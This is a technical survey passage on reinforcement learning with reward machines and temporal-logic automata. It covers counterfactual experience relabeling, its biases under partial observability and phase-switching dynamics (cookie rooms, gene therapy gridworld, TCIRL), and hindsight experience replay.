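Some tasks go on forever, such as patrolling between a yellow and a red zone while avoiding a blue one. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) describes such tasks in linear temporal logic and translates each formula into an automaton. The agent succeeds if the automaton passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Some automata contain jumps, which the agent can make without acting in the environment. If the task is to reach the yellow zone eventually and stay there, the agent jumps when it is ready to stay for good, and if it leaves the zone after that, it fails permanently.

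The number of automaton states is finite, so their method, LCER, copies each transition once for every automaton state and also adds every possible jump. Adding the jumps requires no further assumption about the environment, since a jump changes only the automaton. For learners that need the return of a whole trajectory, LCER replays the trajectory from every initial automaton state and creates a version for each moment at which the agent could have jumped. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a related method whose task state also includes a counter. It makes a copy for every automaton state but starts each copy from the counter's real value, which limits the number of copies.

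Relabeling does not help if the agent is learning the wrong objective, which can happen with ordinary discounting. Suppose action A always succeeds, and the automaton then accepts on every second step. Action B succeeds with probability 0.6, in which case the automaton accepts on every step; otherwise it fails permanently. If each acceptance earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, A has a value of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, and B has a value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The agent therefore chooses B and fails 40% of the time.

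Eventual discounting fixes this by applying the discount only at accepting states, so the time between them no longer matters. A is then worth 10 and B still 6. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's probability of success falls short of the best possible by at most 2 log(1/γ) · m, where m is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes in trajectories that eventually fail. With γ = 0.99 and m = 5, the shortfall is at most about 10 percentage points. The bound gives no guarantee if policies can visit accepting states arbitrarily many times before failing. Because the discount depends on the automaton state, each relabeled copy has to use the discount for its imagined state.

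Over ten runs per experiment, LCER improved learning in three of four environments, but not in a driving simulator. In one of the three, a two-dimensional world with continuous actions, LCER was used with PPO, the on-policy method that did so badly with CRM in Sun and Lespérance's experiments. LCER gives PPO complete trajectories with consistent returns. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) points out that the data are still off-policy, but the result shows that relabeling can help PPO in a simple world despite this.

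### Two objectives at once

An agent with several objectives has no single best policy until someone decides how much each objective matters. It can learn the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that no policy can improve on for one objective without doing worse on another. *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, 2026) gives each objective its own reward machine and combines the machines into one that returns a list of rewards. Each combined state records the progress on every objective. After each step, relabeling generates the experience the agent would have had in each nonterminal combined state.

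Their test environment, ButtonWorld, is a 5 by 5 grid with two buttons, A and B. The agent presses a button by stepping onto its square. One objective rewards the sequence abb and the other baa. The sequences can overlap, so the five presses abbaa complete both. Depending on the version of the task, completing a sequence ends the episode, earns a reward only once, or earns a reward every time.

The learner, Pareto Q-learning, stores a set of value pairs for each state and action and discards any pair that another dominates. Aronis and colleagues trained it with and without relabeling for 50,000 steps, using 30 random seeds and a discount factor of 0.99. They also computed the true Pareto front from a full model of the environment.

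Relabeling made the biggest difference when abb gave a reward once and baa gave one every time. The agent then has to decide how many rounds of baa to complete before abb. More rounds delay the reward for abb but bring forward rewards for baa, so each number of rounds gives a different point on the front. The learner recovered the whole front with relabeling but only a couple of points without it. Aronis and colleagues explain that, without relabeling, the learner first found the policy with the highest abb reward, and that policy's estimated baa value kept rising. The estimates for policies with more rounds of baa always lagged behind, so those policies looked worse on both objectives and the learner discarded them.

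When both sequences produced a reward every time, the learner with relabeling again recovered the whole front, while the baseline missed the two extremes, where the agent ignores one objective, and the exact center, where it alternates perfectly. But when Aronis and colleagues ran policies derived from the learned values, relabeling gave fewer distinct, undominated policies than the baseline and a lower hypervolume, which measures the area between the front and a fixed reference point.

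They attribute this to the test episodes stopping after 200 steps, while the learned values describe behavior that goes on forever. The policies from the relabeled learner usually began by balancing the two objectives and would have diverged later, so many produced nearly the same result near the center. The extreme policies remained but added little to the hypervolume, given the chosen reference point. Relabeling still did better on expected utility, an average over 50 ways of weighting the objectives.

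This explanation is plausible, since at a discount factor of 0.99 about 13% of the total weight lies beyond step 200. It also means the drop does not indicate wrong values, as the learned front matched the true one. Aronis and colleagues report no tests with longer episodes, which would have shown whether the explanation is correct.

Relabeling took between 1.6 and 4.6 times as long to run:

| abb | baa | Combined states | After pruning | Time without relabeling | Time with relabeling |
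|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends episode | ends episode | 9 | 5 | 0.5 min | 0.8 min |
| pays once | pays once | 16 | 10 | 0.6 min | 1.2 min |
| ends episode | pays every time | 9 | 5 | 2.0 min | 4.3 min |
| pays once | pays every time | 12 | 8 | 1.0 min | 4.6 min |
| pays every time | pays every time | 9 | 5 | 3.0 min | 7.5 min |

### Situations that cannot occur

The pruning in the table removes combined states that no sequence of events can produce. For example, the abb machine cannot be in the state that follows an a while the baa machine is in the state that follows a b, because the agent never presses both buttons in one step. Building the combined machine outward from its initial state omits these states.

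Pruning the machine does not remove impossible combinations of task state and environment state. An agent standing on button A has just pressed it, so the abb machine cannot still be in the state before its first a. Relabeling still makes a copy for that case whenever the agent steps off the button. Clocks make the problem much larger. One Taxi task in *About Time* has 51,000 product states, of which the agent visited 1,050 during training. A continuous-time version of another Taxi task has over 23 million, of which the agent visited 2,990. Some of the unvisited states may have been reachable, but *About Time* says a large fraction were not.

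Updates for unreachable states waste only time and memory in a table, but in a neural network they also change weights that the reachable states use. Fitting the unreachable states uses some of the network's capacity and can make its estimates for reachable states better or worse. These updates also take up space in the training batches. This can happen even though every relabeled copy is a correct sample. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* notes that LCER's transitions follow the right probabilities, but the imagined product states may not be feasible. Goals that no agent can reach cause related problems in planning.

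None of these experiments separately measures the harm from copies with unreachable states. Aronis and colleagues and *About Time* used tables. Bester and colleagues tried a neural network on a simple delivery task that did not need the counters. Voloshin and colleagues used networks with shared hidden layers and separate outputs for each automaton state, but they compared LCER only with no relabeling, so their results combine the benefit of the useful copies with any harm from the unreachable ones. Separating the two would require training the same network on equal numbers of copies, with and without the unreachable states.

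## A learned memory under partial observability: the cookie rooms

A reward machine can also serve as a memory for things the agent can no longer see. The cookie domain, introduced in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019), has an orange, a green and a blue room, joined by a hallway. There is no cookie at the start. When the agent presses a button in the orange room, a cookie appears in the green or the blue room at random. Eating it earns a reward of 1, and the agent can then press the button again. If the agent presses the button before eating the cookie, that cookie disappears and a new one appears in a random room.

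The agent sees only the room it is in, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a state s as before, but the agent receives only an observation o, drawn with probability ω(o | s). The hallway looks the same whether the cookie is in the green room, in the blue room or nowhere, so the best direction depends on what the agent saw earlier. To keep track of this, the agent needs a machine, which it has to learn from experience because no designer supplies one. It is given only event detectors, which report where it is, whether there is a cookie in the same room, and whether it has just pressed the button or eaten.

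### Three machines with the same reward

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three machines for this task. All of them give 1 for eating a cookie and 0 for everything else.

| Machine | Task states |
|---|---|
| One state | u₀: always |
| Three states | u₀: go and press the button; u₁: check the blue room; u₂: go to the green room |
| Four states | u₀: no cookie; u₁: cookie in the green or blue room; u₂: cookie in the green room; u₃: cookie in the blue room |

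An algorithm that searches for the smallest machine consistent with the rewards will return the one-state machine, which is useless as a memory. The three-state machine is enough for optimal behavior, since an agent that always checks the blue room first needs no further information. But a learner would have to work out the best policy for every candidate machine to discover this, which would take far too much computation.

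Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for the machine that best predicts what the agent will observe next. They call a machine perfect if, after every possible history,

Pr(o′, r | history, a) = Pr(o′, r | o, u, a).

The current observation and the task state must together predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. The four-state machine meets this condition, but the three-state machine does not. If the agent looks into the green room first and sees the cookie, the three-state machine stays in u₁, so its state does not show that the cookie will be there on the next visit.

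Its four states correspond to the four things an agent can know about the cookie: there is none, it is equally likely to be in either room, it is in the green room, or it is in the blue room. Each of these is a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, given suitable event detectors, a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. They also prove that the best policy based on o and u is then optimal for the original problem.

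### Learning the machine from what can happen next

Estimating the probability of every next observation would take a lot of computation, especially if the observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a criterion that takes less computation because it depends only on the event labels. For each task state u and current label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that have come next in the recorded trajectories. Each recorded step adds log |N(u, σ)| to a machine's score, and the search looks for the machine with the lowest score.

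In the hallway, for example, the one-state machine allows six next labels: the hallway again, the orange room, and the green and blue rooms each with or without a cookie. The four-state machine also allows all six in u₁, but only four in each of its other states, because the agent then knows what it would find in both rooms. In those states, a hallway step adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the objective being minimized, instead of log 6, or about 1.79. With unlimited data, a perfect machine always minimizes this objective, but an imperfect one may too.

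The agent takes 200,000 random steps, then searches for a machine with at most ten states. The search begins with a random machine, repeatedly changes the one transition that lowers the objective most, and restarts from another random machine when no change helps. If the agent later encounters a label that the current machine had ruled out, it adds the new trajectory to its data and searches again. When it finds a better machine, it learns a new policy from scratch.

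To relabel experience, the agent also needs the reward the machine would give in each task state. It estimates this reward by averaging the rewards it has received for each combination of task state and label.

### One step, different odds

Relabeling in the office relied on the next environment state having the same distribution in every task state. In the cookie rooms, this condition fails when the agent steps from the hallway into the green room. The chance of finding a cookie there is 0 in u₀, 1/2 in u₁, 1 in u₂ and 0 in u₃.

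The task state does not influence the cookie. If someone reset the machine from u₂ to u₁ just before the agent entered the green room, the cookie would still be there, so in that sense a relabeled copy correctly describes what would have happened. But the task state and the outcome have a common cause, the cookie's location. The value of entering the green room in u₁ is an average over all the occasions on which the machine reaches u₁ by itself, and the room is empty on half of them. An entry made in u₂ comes from an occasion on which the cookie was certain to be there, so it is not a fair sample for that average.

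When the agent sees only part of the environment, counterfactual relabeling is therefore valid only if p(o′ | o, u, a) is the same for every task state u, even if u has no direct effect on the next environment state. A good memory violates this condition by design, because the search selects machines whose states predict different observations.

### The filter and its limits

Toro Icarte and colleagues partially address the problem with a filter. They update the values for a task state u with a transition only if the transition's label is in N(u, σ), the set of labels that have followed σ in u before. This blocks many copies that combine an observation with a task state in which it could never occur. For example, when the agent enters the green room and sees a cookie, the filter allows updates for u₁ and u₂ but not for u₀ and u₃, where that observation is impossible.

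But the filter checks only whether an outcome is possible, not how likely it is. As an illustration, suppose that the agent has entered the green room 100 times. It made 80 of these entries in u₂, when it knew the cookie was there, and 20 in u₁, when the cookie was equally likely to be in either room:

| Real task state | Entries | Cookie found | Room empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₂: cookie in the green room | 80 | 80 | 0 |
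| u₁: cookie in either room | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| All entries used to update u₁ | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Both outcomes are possible in u₁, so the filter lets all 100 entries through. The agent learns a biased estimate of how often it will find a cookie in u₁, 90% instead of the true 50%.

The size of the bias depends on which room the agent usually checks first. An agent that always checks the blue room first goes to the green room only after finding the blue one empty, so it always finds the cookie there. After relabeling, going to the green room in u₁ appears to succeed every time, and going to the blue room only half the time. This gives the agent a reason to check the green room first, and once it does so regularly, the same error starts to favor the blue room. Switching between the rooms doesn't hurt performance if they are equally far away, but if one is closer, the agent will sometimes walk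 to the farther one first.

The filter can even introduce a new error, because it selects transitions by their outcome. Actions in the cookie domain fail 5% of the time. Suppose a failed move leaves the agent in the hallway, and the agent tries to enter the green room 100 times in u₂ and 100 times in u₀, when there is no cookie anywhere. For u₂, the filter rejects the 95 successful entries made in u₀, because the room was empty, but accepts the five failures. The values for u₂ are then based on 95 successes and ten failures, so moves appear to fail almost twice as often as they do. This particular error is mild, since a failed move only delays the agent slightly.

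The rule of Corazza and colleagues, which shares a step only among task states with the same transition kernel, avoids both errors. If the agent applied this rule to each kind of step in the cookie rooms, it could share an entry to the green room between u₀ and u₃, where the room is always empty, but not with u₁ or u₂. It could share moves within the hallway among all four states. However, the agent would first have to know which task states have the same odds, and the sets N(u, σ) do not contain this information.

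### Faster but less stable learning

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested their method in the cookie domain and two others with the same layout of rooms:

- In the symbol domain, the orange room displays one of three card suits and sometimes an arrow. The agent has to go to the matching symbol in the room indicated by the arrow, or in either room if there is no arrow. It receives 1 for the right symbol and −1 for a wrong one.
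- In the 2-keys domain, two locked doors stand between the agent and a cup of coffee. Each needs a different key, the keys are in random rooms, and the agent can carry only one at a time.

They trained two learners on top of the learned machines. One was double DQN, which received the observation and the task state and did no relabeling. The other was a deep version of QRM, which had a network for each task state and used relabeling and the filter. The baselines, which had no reward machine, were double DQN with the last ten observations as input, and A3C, ACER and PPO, each with a recurrent neural network as memory. All four baselines also received the event labels.

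None of the baselines made much progress in any domain, even though the plots show the best baseline result at each point in training and the median of 30 runs for the learned machines. Ten observations should have been enough in principle, because the agent can walk from any room to another in fewer than ten steps. Agents with a learned machine reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and a near-optimal one in the symbol domain.

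Relabeling made learning faster and, in the 2-keys domain, also produced considerably better policies. The 2019 paper attributes that advantage to shared experience, which spreads a rare reward back through the earlier stages more quickly. However, the comparison does not isolate relabeling, because the two learners also differed in whether they used one network or several.

Relabeling also made learning less stable when the agent found its machine by tabu search, which keeps a list of recent candidates and does not return to them. Toro Icarte and colleagues suspect that the machines caused this. Tabu search usually found slightly worse machines than local search with restarts. With a million steps of cookie data and up to ten states, the objective it minimizes was about 2% higher on average. Flaws in a machine should do more harm to a learner that uses the machine to generate training data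 than to one that only takes the task state as an input.

This explanation fits the results better than the filter's bias alone, because both search methods used the same filter. But the two problems can make each other worse. A poor machine puts more distinct situations into one task state, so more labels count as possible there and the filter blocks less. The experiments did not measure the bias directly, and the good result in the cookie domain does not rule it out, since an agent can overestimate its chances in u₁ and still collect cookies efficiently.

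### A force that the labels do not reveal

Toro Icarte and colleagues also describe a task on which their method would fail. A cookie lies above the agent, but an invisible force pulls the agent down, so trying to move up usually moves it down. A button turns the force on or off. The best plan is to press the button and then walk up to the cookie. The detectors only register when the agent presses the button or eats the cookie.

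A perfect machine for this task needs only two states, one for each setting of the force. But the search may not find it, because pressing the button changes only the odds of each movement, which the cost function does not take into account. The same labels can still come next, and the agent can still eventually reach the cookie with the force on.

Relabeling would bias the agent's estimates even with the perfect machine. An ordinary move has an empty label, which is possible in both task states, so the filter accepts every such move. Suppose that moving up works 10% of the time with the force on and 95% with it off, and that the agent has tried it equally often in each case. The estimate for both task states will then be 52.5%. Pressing the button is the most important action in the task, but it will appear to change nothing, so the agent will have no reason to do it. In the cookie rooms,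 by contrast, the bias may only distort a value.

Some later methods learn the memory from frequencies instead. Corazza and colleagues describe an algorithm by Abadi and Brafman that groups histories according to how often each next state follows them. This could detect the force, but it needs many visits to similar histories. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) points out that the probability of any single history can shrink exponentially with its length, so comparing histories one by one may require exponentially many episodes. Its algorithms build up memory states gradually and pool the data from all histories that lead to the same state. They can learn a near-optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in the problem's parameters.

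### Correcting the odds

If the agent knew the odds in each task state, it could give relabeled transitions different weights. Tirinzoni, Sessa and colleagues (2018), in *Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for transitions that come from a different task with different dynamics. Each transition gets the weight

w = p_target(s′ | s, a) / p_source(s′ | s, a),

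so outcomes that are more common in the source task than in the target task count for less. Task states could play the role of tasks here, although no published method seems to have combined these weights with a learned reward machine.

The 100 entries to the green room show why this would be difficult. Finding a cookie has probability 1 in u₂ and 1/2 in u₁, so each of the 80 entries from u₂ gets a weight of 1/2 when used for u₁, and together they count as 40. The 20 entries from u₁ keep their full weight, which gives 50 finds and ten empty rooms, or a rate of 83%. This is still far from 50% because the agent never finds an empty room in u₂, and reweighting those entries cannot add an outcome they don't contain. The error bound that Tirinzoni and colleagues prove has a term for this problem, which does not shrink with more data. The term depends on how far the average weight is from 1, and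 the average for the entries from u₂ is only 1/2.

Dividing by the odds in the pooled data solves that problem. A find then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and an empty room gets 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each outcome has a total weight of 50. But the agent needs the 0.5 to compute these weights, and it can estimate that number only from the 20 entries it made in u₁, so relabeling does not help it learn those odds faster. According to *Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences* (2021), errors in the estimated weights can also make it counterproductive to train on all the data from another task, even after reweighting.

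A different solution is to separate memory about the environment from memory about the reward. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) learns two machines. A transition machine, with state q, stores what the agent needs to predict its next observation, and a reward machine, with state u, stores what it needs to predict the reward. In one example, the agent needs a key to enter a locked room with a toilet, and it earns a reward for sitting on a sofa after visiting the toilet. The transition machine tracks whether the agent has the key, and the reward machine tracks whether it has visited the toilet.

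Wu and colleagues use ordinary Q-learning on the combination of o, u and q, without relabeling, and their method works only in deterministic environments. But the separation suggests a safe way to relabel. If o, q and a are enough to predict the next observation, an algorithm can change u and keep q, because the next observation has the same probability for every u. An agent could then learn from a walk to the sofa before visiting the toilet how to make the same walk afterwards. In the cookie rooms, there would be nothing to relabel, because the one-state machine already predicts every reward and all of the useful memory is about where the cookie is.

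## Task history that changes the environment: the gene therapy gridworld

In the cookie rooms, the task state only carries information about where the cookie is, but in some other tasks the agent's history changes the environment itself. Corazza and colleagues study this case with a simulated patient on a 5 by 5 grid, where the agent can visit four gene sites, G1 to G4, and a medicine cell. Symptom levels range from 0 to 9 and start at 5. Each step earns a reward of 1 − D/9, where D is the symptom level after the step, so an agent that keeps the patient healthy earns close to 1 per step.

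At first, the symptom level rises by one with probability 0.75 on each step and otherwise stays the same. Once the agent has visited G1, G2, G1 and G4 in that order, possibly with other visits in between, the patient starts to recover permanently, and the symptom level instead falls by one with probability 0.75 on each step. Corazza and colleagues call the periods before and after this switch Phase 1 and Phase 2. A dose of medicine lowers the symptom level by five but sets a harm level to its maximum of 9. The harm level falls by one per step, and a second dose before it reaches zero ends the episode.

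The agent sees its position, the symptoms and the harm level, but not the phase or the sites it has visited. An automaton with five task states can supply the missing memory by counting how many of the four visits the agent has made in the right order. The automaton determines which of two transition kernels applies, while the reward depends only on the symptoms. This resembles the transition machine of Wu and colleagues, but in a stochastic environment. The example draws on *Mining Causal Signal Temporal Logic Formulas for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Partovi Aria and Xu, 2025), where the environment state records the mutation status of each gene. The agent here needs an automaton because it lacks that record.

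### Relabeling across the switch

CRM's assumption that the task state does not affect the next environment state is still common. For example, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) splits the transition kernel of the product process into p(s′ | s, a) and the automaton's transition, and one of its algorithms relies on this split to make counterfactual updates. In the gene therapy grid, the next environment state depends on the task state as well as on s and a.

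Suppose an agent takes equally many steps before and after the switch, without using medicine, and trains every task state on all of them. At symptom levels between the two extremes, it would learn these odds:

| Steps used | Symptoms rise | No change | Symptoms fall | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 only | 75% | 25% | 0% | +0.75 |
| Phase 2 only | 0% | 25% | 75% | −0.75 |
| Both, pooled | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 0 |

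A patient who starts at level 5 reaches an average level of 8 after four steps in Phase 1 and 2 after four steps in Phase 2. When the data from both phases are pooled, the patient appears to stay at 5 on average in either phase, so the agent has no reason to visit the gene sites.

A different mix of steps changes the pooled odds, but the two phases still look the same to the agent. Every copy of a step has the same reward and the same s′. The copies are updated using the value of s′ in different task states, but if all task states start with equal values, those values stay equal after each update. The agent therefore learns exactly what a Q-learner without an automaton would learn. With a reward machine, the copies would have had different rewards, which would have separated the values of the task states.

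Corazza and colleagues did not test relabeling across the switch, but they trained a Q-learner without an automaton. At the end of training, it averaged a return of 32.0 per episode of up to 100 steps, compared with 83.7 for a Q-learner that knew the correct automaton from the start.

More experience would not fix this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* that pooling updates from tasks with different kernels can cause a bias that does not vanish with more data from the target task. They correct the bias with probability ratios like those of Tirinzoni and colleagues, but such ratios would fail here for the same reason as in the cookie rooms. Symptoms never rise in Phase 2, so the agent cannot learn from Phase 2 steps, however they are weighted, that symptoms rise in Phase 1.

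### The same-kernel rule

Corazza and colleagues reuse a transition only among task states that select the same transition kernel. Suppose the agent takes action a in environment state s and task state u, and observes s′, the events σ and the reward r. The algorithm then updates Q(s, ū, a) for every task state ū in the same phase as u, using the target

r + γ max Q(s′, δ(ū, σ), a′),

where δ is the automaton's transition function. With the correct automaton, a Phase 1 step updates four task states. A Phase 2 step updates only one, because a single task state covers everything after the switch.

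The agent can still learn about the switch from steps that do not trigger it. Suppose it walks onto G4 before visiting any other site. If it had already visited G1, G2 and G1, this step would have completed the sequence. The new kernel applies only from the next step on, so the probability of symptoms rising during this step would have been the same. The counterfactual update for that task state is therefore valid, and its target includes the value of being at G4 in Phase 2. Once the agent has a rough estimate of that value, it can learn how to reach Phase 2 from visits to G4 that don't complete the sequence.

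### Finding the automaton

In *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (2025), the agent starts with a diagram of the temporal and causal relations in its environment. Corazza and colleagues instead infer the automaton with the temporal-causal inference for reinforcement learning (TCIRL) algorithm.

TCIRL relies on markers, which are events that can occur in only one phase. A rise in symptoms proves that the switch had not happened before that step, and a fall that the medicine does not explain proves that it had. Choosing the markers takes knowledge of the domain, but not of the sequence that triggers the switch. Between the extreme symptom levels, a marker appears on three steps out of four, and a single one settles the phase. The algorithm works as follows:

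1. Start with a hypothesis automaton that has one task state and never leaves Phase 1.
2. Run an episode of Q-learning on the product states, using the hypothesis to track the task state.
3. Check the hypothesis against the markers. The episode is a counterexample if the hypothesis was in Phase 2 just before a rise in symptoms, or in Phase 1 just before an unexplained recovery.
4. After a counterexample, store the episode and find the smallest automaton that agrees with the markers in all stored episodes.
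5. Give the new automaton's task states starting values from the old table, and return to step 2.

In step 4, TCIRL uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The formula describes where each event leads in an automaton with n task states, which task states belong to Phase 2, and which task state each stored history reaches. It also forbids any return from Phase 2 to Phase 1. TCIRL tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the solver finds a solution. The loop comes from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), which used it to infer reward machines from observed rewards.

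The solver treats every marker as certain, even a false one. If a measurement error showed rising symptoms after a real recovery in the same episode, no automaton of any size could satisfy both markers, and the implementation would stop with an error after trying up to ten task states. A false marker that contradicts no other evidence would be worse, because TCIRL would fit a wrong automaton to it without warning.

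### When the method converges

According to the first of two theorems, the hypothesis settles with probability 1 on an automaton that gives the correct phase after every history that can occur before an episode ends. The theorem assumes that:

- the environment switches permanently from one fixed kernel to another, and a finite automaton can recognize the histories that cause the switch;
- markers are never wrong, and for every wrong hypothesis there is a possible episode whose markers expose it;
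- the probability of a random action never drops below some positive minimum;
- episodes are long enough to expose every wrong hypothesis that the search might produce.

Each counterexample permanently rules out the current hypothesis. The search never needs more task states than the smallest correct automaton has, so it can produce only finitely many hypotheses. If a hypothesis is wrong, random exploration eventually produces an episode that contradicts it.

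The second theorem adds the usual Q-learning conditions on learning rates and exploration. Under these conditions, the Q-values converge to the optimal values for the final automaton, and the resulting policy is optimal in the original environment. This also holds with counterfactual updates that follow the same-kernel rule.

Corazza and colleagues prove that episodes of |S| · n² steps are long enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and n is the number of task states in the smallest correct automaton. The gene therapy grid has 25 positions, ten symptom levels and ten harm levels, so there are 2,500 combinations and the bound is about 62,500 steps. Episodes in the experiments had at most 100 steps. That may well be enough, since the bound is a worst case, but the proof does not establish it.

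### Results in two environments

In the second environment, the agent manages traffic on a road with three intersections. One light is red at any time, and on each step the agent either holds the red light in place or advances it to the next intersection. The reward is 1 minus one eighth of the longest queue. Three hold-advance pairs in a row permanently make traffic worse. The average number of cars that can leave at a green light drops from 2.2 to 0.5 per step, and average arrivals increase from 0.5 to 0.67. This time, the agent should avoid the switch. Two or more departures from a queue in one step mark Phase 1, and two or more arrivals mark Phase 2.

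The final returns below are averages over 50 runs of 500,000 steps, without counterfactual updates:

| Learner | Gene therapy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TCIRL | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Q-learning, automaton known | 83.7 | 64.3 |
| Q-learning, no automaton | 32.0 | 21.2 |
| Double DQN, last four observations | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| Double DQN, current observation only | 10.6 | 29.3 |

In the gene therapy task, TCIRL found exactly the right automaton in every run. The Q-learner without an automaton took a dose of medicine on the second step in 95% of its test episodes, while TCIRL took any medicine in only 3.7%. In the traffic task, TCIRL's final automata differed from the true one only after two advances in a row, which end the episode anyway.

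In the traffic task, Corazza and colleagues found a fixed cycle of holds and advances that needs only the last four observations and earns 63.2, almost as much as TCIRL. The traffic results therefore do not show that an agent needs an automaton for this task. The neural network given the same four observations could have learned this cycle but did not.

### While the hypothesis is still wrong

The same-kernel rule depends on the hypothesis to identify which task states share a kernel. A wrong hypothesis can mix the two phases even in ordinary Q-learning updates, and counterfactual updates can spread the error further. If the hypothesis switches to Phase 2 too early, only one task state receives wrong samples, because the smallest automaton has at most one for Phase 2. If the hypothesis misses the switch, a step from Phase 2 updates every task state that it assigns to Phase 1. The patient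 then seems to recover without treatment, which makes completing the sequence look less useful.

Such a mistake can persist even as the agent collects more data. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) proves that data from a fixed policy may never distinguish two candidate automata, even if the policy visits every automaton state. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze can wait or run. In one model, running reveals a cue from the start of the episode, and in the other it gives a random result. If the agent always waits, both models fit its data equally well, no matter how much it collects. The paper also gives an algorithm that detects such cases for a given pair of models and returns the state and action the agent should try.

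TCIRL's random actions prevent a permanent deadlock, but a deadlock can still last a very long time. In a deterministic environment with four actions and an exploration rate of 0.01, the agent has a 0.0025 probability of taking any particular action that its policy does not favor. If exposing an error required four such actions in a row, each attempt would succeed with a probability of about 4 in 100 billion.

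The agents found their errors while they were still exploring often. In gene therapy, TCIRL revised its hypothesis an average of 2.2 times per run and never after step 80,000, when the exploration rate was still about 0.2. In traffic, it made an average of 4.6 revisions and none after step 29,000, when the rate was still above 0.9. To save computation, the implementation looked for new counterexamples only every 10,000 steps in gene therapy, so an agent could keep training on a refuted hypothesis for up to that long.

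### Keeping old values after a revision

A revised automaton has new task states, which the old value table doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues transfer values only between equivalent states, meaning states that give the same outputs for every future sequence of events. TCIRL instead runs the prefixes of all stored episodes through both automata and counts how often each old task state coincides with each new one. Each new state starts with the values of the old state it coincides with most often.

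The old values may contain errors from the wrong hypothesis. TCIRL limits their effect by resetting the learning rate to 1 after each revision, so the first update of an entry replaces the transferred value. Until then, the old value affects the agent's choices and the targets for other entries. The convergence theorems hold for any starting values.

Over the first 100,000 steps, average return was 15.5 points higher in gene therapy and 4.5 points higher in traffic with value transfer than with a fresh table after each revision. The fresh-table version also restarted its exploration schedule, which helped it. A variant that preferred equivalent task states differed from TCIRL's rule by only 0.2 points in gene therapy and 0.7 in traffic. At the end of training, all three versions were within one point of each other.

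### What counterfactual updates added

Corazza and colleagues then added counterfactual updates under the same-kernel rule, both to TCIRL and to the Q-learner that knew the automaton:

| | Gene therapy: TCIRL | Gene therapy: automaton known | Traffic: TCIRL | Traffic: automaton known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the first 100,000 steps | 4.2 | 3.4 | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| Task states updated per step | 1.9 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
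| Final return without the updates | 83.6 | 83.7 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| Final return with the updates | 86.2 | 86.1 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

The early gain was much larger in traffic than in gene therapy because random actions rarely trigger the switch in traffic. The agent there spent almost all its time in Phase 1, where each step can update six task states. About half of these updates concern impossible situations, since the environment state shows whether the last action was an advance and most task states are compatible with only one of the two possibilities. In gene therapy, the agents soon learned to trigger the switch and then spent most of their time in Phase 2, which has only one task state and so no others to share experience with.

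The updates also improved the final policies. In gene therapy, TCIRL had reached Phase 2 by the tenth step in 91.7% of test episodes with the updates and 52.1% without them. Returns without the updates had stopped improving, changing by less than 0.1 points over the last 100,000 steps. In traffic, where the optimal policy earns 68.3, the agents were still improving when training ended.

TCIRL gained about as much from the updates as the learner with the correct automaton, so relabeling under wrong hypotheses probably did little lasting harm in these runs. This is weak evidence that it would do little harm in harder environments, because these agents corrected their hypotheses early and had most of their training left to repair the values.

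## Hindsight goals and lucky outcomes: the random-jump action

In the gene therapy task, relabeling fails because the agent's history changes the environment. Changing a goal doesn't do this, since the floor is equally slippery whether the agent's goal is the kitchen or the office. But relabeling with a new goal can still bias the values if the algorithm picks that goal based on where the agent ended up.

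### How hindsight experience replay works

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced HER, a method for tasks in which the agent learns only whether it has succeeded. In one example, the agent has to turn a random starting string of n bits into a random target string by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 on every step until the two match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that explores at random will almost never see any other reward. But every episode ends at some string, and the agent's actions were a correct way to reach that string.

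HER works with any off-policy learner. With Q-learning, it runs as follows:

1. Draw a goal g and run an episode, choosing actions for g.
2. Store each transition in the replay buffer with g and the reward for g.
3. For each transition, pick k hindsight goals at random from those the agent achieved later in the same episode. This is the "future" strategy.
4. Store a copy of the transition for each hindsight goal g′, with the reward recomputed for g′.
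5. Sample transitions from the buffer and update the values. For a copy with goal g′, the target is r(s′, g′) + γ max Q(s′, a′, g′).

The algorithm needs a reward function that works for any goal, and a function that returns the goal achieved in each state. If the task is to push a box to a target position, the second function returns the box's current position.

On the bit-flipping task, a deep Q-learning agent could handle at most 13 bits without HER but easily handled 50 with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly with HER but none without it. A policy for the third task worked on a physical arm in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise added to the observations.

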